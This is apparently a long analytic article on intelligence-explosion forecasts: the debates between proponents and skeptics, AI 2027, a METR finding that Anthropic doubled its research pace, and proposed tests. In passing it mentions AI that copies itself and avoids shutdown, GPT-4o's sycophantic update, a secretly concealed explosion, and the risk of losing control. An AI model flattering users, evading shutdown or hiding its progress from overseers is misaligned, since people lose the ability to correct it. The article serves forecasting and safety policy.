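Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version of a useful technology is usually easier to make and almost as valuable, so someone makes it first. If so, AI that is mediocre at AI research should arrive before AI that is excellent at it, and the economy should change a great deal before superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain. It has nearly the same parts as a chimpanzee's, but only people have built a technological civilisation, which suggests that a small change can push a mind past an important threshold. Christiano replied that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for technology. The blogger Scott Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap when it finally does. AI companies have been trying to make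 their products useful all along, so they are less likely to have missed such a large gain.

Technology does sometimes improve in jumps. Katja Grace and colleagues examined 38 technological trends and found ten large, clear jumps, although they had looked for trends likely to contain them. In 1919, the first nonstop transatlantic flight cut the fastest crossing from days to hours. Planes had been improving gradually, but until then none could fly far enough to compete with ships.

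AI's help with research has grown more in the way Christiano expected than in the way Yudkowsky did. Programmers first used it to complete lines of code, then to write whole programs, and now to run experiments. In 2008, Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might push an AI fairly smoothly to average human ability before it could improve itself, but he thought this less likely and wrote that it would count against him to some degree. He did not think AI could continue smoothly past the best humans without an explosion, and that prediction has not been settled.

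Yudkowsky won a bet with Christiano about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Longterm Wiki records that in 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16%, while Christiano thought it less likely. AI did win gold by then. This is weak evidence for sudden progress, because steady improvement that was faster than Christiano expected could have produced the same result.

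Competition has also remained close. Hanson wrote *Foom Update* on Overcoming Bias when AI had produced impressive demonstrations but few products. He observed that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which is still true of the leading models on Epoch AI's index. He also observed that these systems did almost nothing to improve themselves, but that is out of date now that AI writes most of the code at leading companies.

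But gradual progress can be very fast. Christiano himself now takes seriously the possibility of superintelligence within a year. A steady lead can also matter more as progress accelerates. If one company stays three months ahead while both start to improve ten times as fast, its lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace.

### Lambert's friction

Nathan Lambert argued in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) that AI will keep helping to improve AI, but that some of the gain will be lost in each round. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

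Agents can lower a small model's prediction error by running experiments, but a lower error doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. Lambert says that in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a product, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He had earlier pointed on Interconnects to GPT-4o, which became so flattering after a 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew the update.

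The systems are also becoming more complex. GPT-4 began as a single model that answered every question, whereas ChatGPT now also relies on search, memory and tools for running code. Lambert expects each improvement to matter less as developers add more components. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder.

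Finally, Lambert doubts that a company can make good use of thousands of similar agents. If a model has an idea once in a hundred attempts, 500 agents will almost certainly find it, and the next 5,000 will mostly find it again. People also have trouble directing so many agents. A researcher can usefully manage three or four, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that people still choose which part of the code AI should improve, and that Anthropic's developers have to check AI's code line by line.

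The growth model already includes some of this friction. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 63 times as fast. Lambert goes further and thinks additional agents eventually add almost nothing. If so, λ would fall towards zero as the workforce grew, and even a large gain in efficiency would no longer speed up research.

METR found that Anthropic has doubled its pace, so friction hasn't yet cancelled out AI's help. This doesn't refute Lambert, who expected 2026 to feel like a huge step and warned that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply before it levels off. Lambert's argument would be easier to test if he had said how much progress would count against it.

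### From a program to a research staff

Proponents now usually describe an automated research staff instead of a program that edits itself. A proponent who replied to Lambert on Interconnects summarised the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which a company develops AI that beats people at every part of AI research and uses a fifth of its computing power to run 200,000 copies. Each copy works 40 times as fast as a person, so the copies do the work of about 8 million people. They run experiments and train a better model, which then takes over the research.

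| | Self-rewriting program | Automated research staff |
|---|---|---|
| How AI improves | It edits its own code | It runs experiments and trains a successor |
| Hardware | A desktop or small cluster | Some of the world's largest clusters |
| Who could start it | A small team | A few rich companies |
| Time needed | Hours to weeks | Months to years |

The new theory includes part of the old one. In 2008, Yudkowsky already expected the fastest growth to begin when AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. He wrote that the AI would have to be able to rewrite the standard AI textbook as well as its own code.

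The objection about opacity mostly does not apply to an automated staff, which can improve models by experiment, as people do. The objection about computing power still partly holds, because only a company with enormous clusters could run such a staff. But several companies already have such clusters, and once they have trained a model, they can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Running the copies would still leave fewer chips for their experiments.

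The proponent's figures also assume that adding researchers speeds up research far less than proportionally. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but in *AI 2027* the equivalent of 8 million speeds up research only about 25-fold. These figures don't settle his disagreement with Lambert about how soon AI will master the messier parts of research.

Under the changed theory, the explosion would be slower, and it would be harder to hide because a small team can't conceal a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Yudkowsky has since called for an international ban on very large clusters of AI chips, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* takes as a sign that he may have changed his mind about computing power. He could support the ban without having changed his mind, since today's methods need large clusters even if better ones might not. If researchers found such methods,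 the basement scenario would become possible again and the ban would be much harder to enforce.

People can see a data centre without knowing what its owner has achieved there. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed a hypothetical intelligence explosion that took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed it after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show how much a company can still keep secret.

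## Direct debates between the two sides, 2023 to 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly from analogies, because in 2008 no AI system could do much to help build another. Since 2023, the two sides have had real systems to argue about. Many of the debaters have also given probabilities or dates, so readers can check who changed their mind.

### Eight weeks of arguing about risk

The most carefully designed exchange took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute had found in an earlier tournament that subject experts and good general forecasters disagreed widely about threats to humanity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and gave them eight weeks to find out why.

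Half of the participants were "concerned" experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The 11 skeptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which isn't the same as whether there will be an intelligence explosion. But one of the main sources of their disagreement was how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field.

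| Median forecast | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before the project) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same (after the project) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI surpasses people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

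The groups moved slightly closer together, though many participants didn't attribute their change of view to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding.

The forecasts about AI's abilities and influence are the most relevant to an explosion. Both groups thought very capable AI was likely this century, but the skeptics expected it to take centuries longer to become the main force in the world. Their view is hard to reconcile with expecting such AI to improve itself rapidly. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

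The institute asked everyone to look for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two sides by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

A hypothetical example shows why even a good crux does little to narrow the disagreement. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% would go up to 24% if METR found those abilities and down to 14% if it didn't, while a skeptic at 0.1% would go up to 0.3% or down to 0.05%. A positive finding would worry both more, but it would widen the gap between them from 19.9 to 23.7 points. A negative finding would narrow it to about 14. If they agree on how likely each finding is, the two effects cancel out on average.

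The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, or making AI do what people intend, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities, which takes up much of the public argument, wasn't a strong crux for either group.

### Cotra and Narayanan

In April 2025, the magazine Asterisk published a conversation between Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan about whether AI progress has a speed limit. Neither gave a probability. Narayanan thought yes-or-no forecasting questions were too narrow and preferred to judge whole worldviews against many indicators.

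Narayanan based his case on the claim that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations. He and Cotra both saw the speed of takeoff as a key disagreement. Cotra feared that companies would use AI almost entirely for AI research, so that people outside would see little change until very powerful systems arrived. Narayanan predicted that the rest of the world would change gradually whatever happened inside the companies.

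Cotra suspected that they were asking different questions, so both could be right. He was asking when AI would do every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, while she was asking where the first explosive consequence would appear, which depends on the least cautious.

Narayanan and Cotra also had different explanations for why AI agents were unreliable. Narayanan expected companies to need a long time to make agents reliable, although he said this wasn't logically necessary. Cotra thought agents mainly lacked two abilities, noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and that reliability might come quickly once they had both.

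Neither changed position, but Cotra suggested two things that Narayanan agreed would shift his view. One was evidence from inside AI companies that AI was rapidly taking over broad decisions, from leading teams to buying supplies. The other was a general assistant, available by 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. Both wanted companies to be more open so that outsiders could see such changes coming.

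### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks later. The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated the two papers as opposite extremes and looked for a position between them.

In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to combining the two sides' views. They wrote that each side's beliefs about how technology affects society are connected, so picking some from each can produce a view that contradicts itself. They added that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

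This is a good reason not to mix the two accounts, but people can still hold a middle position without contradicting themselves, for example by thinking there is a 20% chance that *AI 2027* is broadly right and an 80% chance that Narayanan and Kapoor are.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote a long reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology". They thought he mostly talked past them. Alexander treated recursive self-improvement as a crux and was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They answered that it wasn't a crux for them, because AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened, which makes it at least a weak crux.

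Their argument about human limits was no more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not forecast events such as elections much better than trained teams of people. Alexander replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made people the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools and training as part of human ability, so a limit on the unaided brain didn't bear on their prediction.

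The two sides also disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI. The AI Futures Project had cited a study in which most doctors used ChatGPT for help with clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Many of the other uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes.

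Both sides can cite Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In 2021, he published a forecast of the years up to 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". He admitted in a podcast with one of them that his predictions about the effects on society were much less accurate.

### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, Kapoor, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project attended a two-day workshop at CSET. They tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they couldn't. Carlini then drafted a statement, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, revised it with Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

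Most of the agreement depends on the idea of "strong AGI", which the group defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people. They all expected AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so research would speed up, but not dramatically. If strong AGI arrived within a decade, none of them would call the result normal.

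They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that independent auditors should evaluate the most advanced models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a secret intelligence explosion, but they joined the others in calling one dangerous and asking governments to watch for it.

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | Not soon; people will still outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
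| Can a company build it in the laboratory? | Yes, and automated AI research will get it there quickly | No, it needs feedback from the real world |
| What follows once AI automates AI research? | Probably an explosion | Progress meets other limits, such as a lack of real-world data |
| Do benchmark scores show what AI can do at work? | Partly, and some are important evidence about AI research | Much less |
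| Can people control very advanced AI without solving alignment? | Probably not | Other methods of control will help |

Some of their shared predictions already look too cautious. They thought it likely that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, but in 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, although people had chosen the problem. They also expected no dramatic acceleration of research before strong AGI. A year later, METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of research, which meets the definition of dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy if AI is the cause.

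Narayanan and Kapoor can accept these results and keep their main claim that AI's effects spread slowly. They had written in their guide that people shouldn't adopt their view because of a disappointing model or reject it because of a breakthrough. This makes their position consistent, but it also means that much of the evidence that persuades the other side can't change their minds.

### Three researchers look for the weak point

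In September 2026, Patel (2026) asked three people who train models to imagine that superintelligence still doesn't exist in 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, imagined AI that excelled at everything people could turn into a benchmark or practice environment but couldn't carry those skills over to the real world. He thought this was unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over.

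John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expected models' weakest abilities to limit how much they speed up research. He said models may write far more code than a person, but they have worse judgment and can't check their own work well enough to make researchers a hundred times as productive. He also described a cycle in which each new model seems like AGI until people have used it for a month.

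Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, wondered how far today's methods are from the best possible learning system. Many people assume that once AI is even 0.1% better than every human researcher, running hundreds of thousands of copies will overcome any other obstacle. O'Neill could imagine the copies falling short if companies kept combining Transformers with reinforcement learning.

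All three were answering a question about how superintelligence might fail to arrive, so their answers don't show that they think it won't arrive. They named three different problems, and solving one wouldn't solve the other two. Millidge's is about experience from outside the laboratory, Schulman's is about missing skills, and O'Neill's is about the limits of a research direction.

### Forecasts before and after METR's report

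Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen have changed their *AI 2027* forecasts several times, and not always in the same direction. When they published the scenario, the median forecast for strong AGI was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By the time of the joint statement, these medians had moved two to four years later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

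Their forecast timelines then began to shorten. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of a new Anthropic model as reasons. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | Strong AGI |
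| November 2025 | 2030 | Strong AGI |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | The same |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

METR's November report caused the sharpest change in forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress from AI alone. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

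They used several methods, most of which extended recent trends and gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from their earlier model after they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. That method deserves caution because those runs come from the most extreme few percent of the model's original predictions, so the result depends on the part of the model that its authors had least reason to trust. Several methods also use the same evidence from Anthropic, so they aren't independent.

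Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that AI progress would be fairly gradual, gave three lectures on the danger in November. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, assuming nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as putting the risk of losing control of AI over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably higher if companies proceed at full speed. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. He had recently joined OpenAI's board, but Patel notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

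Tom Davidson separated two conclusions that are easy to confuse. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. He went through the feedback loop in three stages:

1. *More capable AI supplies more research labour.* This link was much stronger than he had thought.
2. *More labour produces more research.* Here he changed his mind only a little, because a shortage of chips could still slow progress later on.
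3. *More research produces more capable AI.* This looked somewhat stronger, since reinforcement learning had made progress easier.

Davidson thought that a doubling of the pace ruled out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks. In the CES formula, with compute and labour equally important, a doubling from labour alone excludes only an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 or lower. It is consistent with the factory estimate of 0.7, an elasticity that would still prevent a sustained explosion.

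Davidson also argued that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must believe at least one stage is stronger than they had thought. But if Tadepalli is right about research compute, progress could have sped up without any stage being stronger.

Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the changes but thinks many should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described what was happening. He also worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Tadepalli and Ege Erdil still don't expect it that year.

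### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, three weeks after METR's report. The two argued less than Patel had expected.

Their disagreement depended mainly on the software-only explosion. Erdil described it as a scenario in which the supply of chips is fixed, and so is the supply of data, apart from what AI generates. In this scenario, better AI uses its chips and data so much more efficiently that the feedback loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement, producing something like ten years of progress in six months.

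Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected the automated researchers to solve, among other problems, AI's inefficient learning from data. Erdil treated the shortage of outside data as fixed during an explosion, whereas Kokotajlo expected AI to need much less of such data.

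Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Robots that fold laundry would do little to show which of them is right, because a superintelligence could presumably control such robots too.

Erdil's timelines also seem to have shortened, although he has used different milestones. In an earlier discussion with Matthew Barnett, his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was 2055–2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Full automation by 2040 would probably raise growth to at least that level.

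Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what to do and about how very powerful AI would treat people. Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. Both thought governments should stop antagonising China if they might need a treaty with it.

### Researchers outside the debates

People who debate in public may not be typical of AI researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

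Only two of the 25 people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 had such doubts and still saw automation as a serious risk. Some worried that AI would develop faster than people could adapt, or that one company would gain too much power, both of which could happen without an explosion.

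Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many of both.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while more of the academics saw major obstacles. Company researchers said their managers encouraged them to discuss the subject and that they had watched earlier objections fail. One academic said raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Better information inside the companies could explain the difference, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join them, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors.

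The study has several weaknesses. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place before most of the recent acceleration. One researcher had suggested watching for AI with a 40-hour time horizon, then perhaps five doublings away, and by November 2026 METR had measured a time horizon of 27 hours.

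Field and colleagues also told participants that an intelligence explosion would bring "exponential growth in AI capabilities". Exponential growth can mean a constant percentage growth rate, which most economists define as steady progress. A researcher who expected AI to keep improving at today's rate without human help might have accepted the idea of an explosion under Field and colleagues' definition but rejected it under the economists' definition.

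### How far apart the two sides are

Bayes' rule gives a rough way to compare the size of these disagreements. To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, or nine times as likely if he started from 10%. For the median skeptic in the 2023 project to reach the concerned group's final 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The forecasts are about different subjects, but a few surprising results could plausibly close Erdil's gap and not the median skeptic's.

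The two sides' disagreement has narrowed most on what AI can do in the near future, because new models keep providing evidence. Both sides have also come to support policies that make sense on either view, such as requiring companies to report more.

Much of the remaining dispute is about speed. Cotra and Narayanan both thought that AI would eventually help run nearly every company, but Narayanan expected the change to take decades, while Cotra thought it could come within a few years. Disputes about strong AGI are partly about definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a property of an AI system together with its surroundings, so by their definition a company can't finish building it in a laboratory, however capable its models become.

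The most persistent differences come from what each side treats as normal. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after people reached their continents. Narayanan and Kapoor reason from the examples of electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change how people worked.

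The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that this might not reflect temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. METR's report let proponents replace one step in their argument with a measurement, but that measurement couldn't settle whether electricity or the arrival of a new species is the better comparison.

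## What evidence would change minds

Evidence can settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different results. Suppose proponents think there is a 95% chance that AI will write nearly all the code at AI companies, and skeptics think there is a 90% chance. If it happens, someone who thought each side was equally likely to be right should move from 50% to about 51% confidence in the proponents. But if proponents give some other result a 60% chance and skeptics give it 10%, seeing that result should move the same person to 86%, and not seeing it should move them to 31%.

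### Results that both sides expected

Much of the public argument is about numbers that can't show which side is right, such as the share of code that AI writes. By August 2026, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged, yet the company didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The share also can't rise above 100%, so it stops being informative once AI writes all the code.

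Skeptics expect new benchmark records too, but they mainly doubt what the scores imply about real work. Tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the Anthropic document of the same name, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so further progress barely changes the scores.

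A single doubling of research speed is more informative, but it mostly shows how much AI already contributes. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, so METR's finding was new information. But *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* accepts that AI will almost certainly speed up AI research, and doubts only that this will lead to an explosion. Even a feedback loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself would double the pace.

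The pace of progress after the doubling would be stronger evidence. If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, the pace should level off while staff and chips keep growing as before, and fall if they stop growing. If the loop can sustain itself, the pace should keep rising in both cases.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic already uses a doubling as a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. They also cross it if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

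1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as they ever did over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.
2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

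Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If compute and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain per year, the total is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. If compute still contributes only threefold, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold, as much as in three ordinary years. Researchers who were twice as productive would fall well short of that. An earlier version of the policy was ambiguous on this point, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress, not productivity.

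According to Cotra, Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Meeting it would be a serious warning, but it wouldn't settle the argument about an intelligence explosion. The policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, which makes sense for an early warning. Someone who accepts Tadepalli's estimate that AI caused less than half of the acceleration could argue either way about whether the second condition is met. Many skeptics could accept the first two conditions and still reject the third, which Anthropic can judge only by forecasting.

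### Tests that would separate the two sides

Better tests exist for most of the cruxes, though companies would have to run or report several of them.

| Question | What to observe | Proponents expect | Skeptics expect | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can thinking replace chips? | Progress per unit of research compute as AI labour grows tenfold, then a hundredfold | Both steps help a great deal | The second step helps much less | AI companies |
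| Can talent make up for few chips? | Where important new methods come from | Some come from companies with few chips | Nearly all come from companies with many | Outside researchers |
| Do small experiments carry over? | Gains predicted from small models, compared with gains in large ones | Predictions hold over ever larger jumps in size | Predictions miss the most valuable methods | AI companies |
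| Do checkable skills carry over? | Quality of research that no machine can grade | It improves nearly as fast as coding | It falls further behind | METR, universities |
| Can AI do without outside data? | Real examples AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job | The number falls fast as AI does more research | The number stays high | Companies with outside testers |
| Do rounds get shorter? | Time from one model to the better one it helps build | It keeps shrinking | It stays at months | Companies reporting to regulators |
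| Does software progress need more chips? | Software progress after compute growth slows | It continues or speeds up | It slows too | Companies, and outsiders later |

The second tenfold increase in AI labour would be the most informative, because the first has a fairly similar effect whether or not chips set a ceiling on progress. If research compute stays fixed and is as important as labour, the second increase multiplies the pace of software progress by 3.2 if there is no ceiling, but by only 1.6 under the factory estimate (ρ = −0.4). A company could test this by giving several teams the same chips but different amounts of AI labour for a few months. Keeping the chips the same would also avoid Tadepalli's objection that Anthropic may have added chips and AI help at the same time.

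**Companies with few chips.** This test works best on years when people did nearly all the research. AI researchers run on chips, so an automated company that is short of chips is also short of labour. CSET expects that once a company's research is highly automated, how much it can accelerate will depend heavily on its access to compute. A company with few chips can also keep up by copying, so a method that it invents and richer rivals then adopt would be better evidence than a high benchmark score.

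**Small experiments.** Researchers would need to write down each prediction from small experiments before training the large model, because it is easy to find a trend that fits the results afterwards. The predictions would also have to stay accurate as the experiments shrink, for example from a thousandth of the full size to a ten-thousandth.

**Work that can't be graded automatically**

CSET ranks research skills in four levels, from engineering to running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. It knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Evidence about the top level may also arrive only shortly before AI can do everything, so CSET suggests measuring how long AI takes to get from each level to the next.

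**Slower growth in compute.** In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons, then growing about tenfold a year, would probably grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' compute. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. The slowdown could still come in 2027. If it does, and software progress slows along with compute growth, proponents of a software-only explosion will have to explain why progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

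### The most valuable measurement

About half of Tadepalli's simulations end in an explosion, so their outcome is almost as uncertain as a coin flip. To find which input would do most to settle the outcome, he calculated for each one how much the variance in the outcome would fall, on average, if researchers knew that input exactly.

| Input | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
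| Growth in research labour | 11% |
| How research work divides between short and long tasks | 2% |
| How easily one research task replaces another (σ) | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | About 0% |
| Everything except efficiency progress, together | 24% |

The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs. Removing 45% of the variance leaves, on average, about as much uncertainty as a forecast of 84% or 16%.

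The growth rate of METR's time horizon has almost no effect on the model's outcome, even though it is one of the most closely watched numbers in AI. Researchers already know it fairly precisely, and a lack of capability rarely prevents an explosion in the simulations.

Estimates of efficiency progress, by contrast, differ more than tenfold. The lowest, a continuous growth rate of 0.09 a year (about 9%), counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. The highest is 1.17 (3.2-fold a year), which Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the falling price of using open models to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Its 90% interval is 1.5- to 6.8-fold a year.

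AI companies could measure this better than outsiders because they know how much computing power their AI systems use and don't have to infer it from prices. They could record how much computing power their systems need each year to complete the same set of research tasks. But even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle the argument about compute, because the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

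### The CSET workshop

The July 2025 workshop that led to the joint statement dealt more broadly with the automation of AI research. CSET brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants included Carlini, Kapoor, Larsen, Greenblatt and Kathleen Fisher, a former office director at DARPA, the US defence research agency. CSET published the findings in January 2026.

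Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levelled off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. CSET describes four possibilities:

- *Explosion:* AI takes over more and more of the research, and its boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold.
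- *Fizzle:* AI takes over the research in the same way, but each round yields too little to keep progress accelerating.
- *Amdahl's law:* AI never learns some of the tasks, and those tasks set the pace. The name comes from a rule about computer performance.
- *Expanding pie:* People keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

In all four, AI starts by taking over part of the research, so early data fit any of them.

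CSET proposed three groups of indicators: AI's broad abilities, its scores on research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. It marked three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks that AI can complete, companies' measurements of their own research progress, and researchers' impressions.

Two indicators that CSET didn't mark may separate the sides better. The first is whether people keep taking on new kinds of work in AI research, which supports the expanding pie view, or only give up tasks to AI, which counts against it. The second is how much compute companies give to experiments designed mainly by AI, because a company that distrusts AI's judgment won't use scarce chips to test its ideas.

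CSET doubted that new data would settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a skeptic may see a lack of general intelligence, while a proponent blames poor software tools and expects AI to improve rapidly once the tools do. When AI takes over more research tasks, a proponent expects the rest to follow sooner, while a skeptic says that AI took the easily defined tasks and that progress will soon stall. Both sides could make their explanations testable by attaching dates. The proponent could say when better tools should have fixed the problem, and the skeptic could say which tasks AI still won't be able to do in two years.

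### Secrecy and delay

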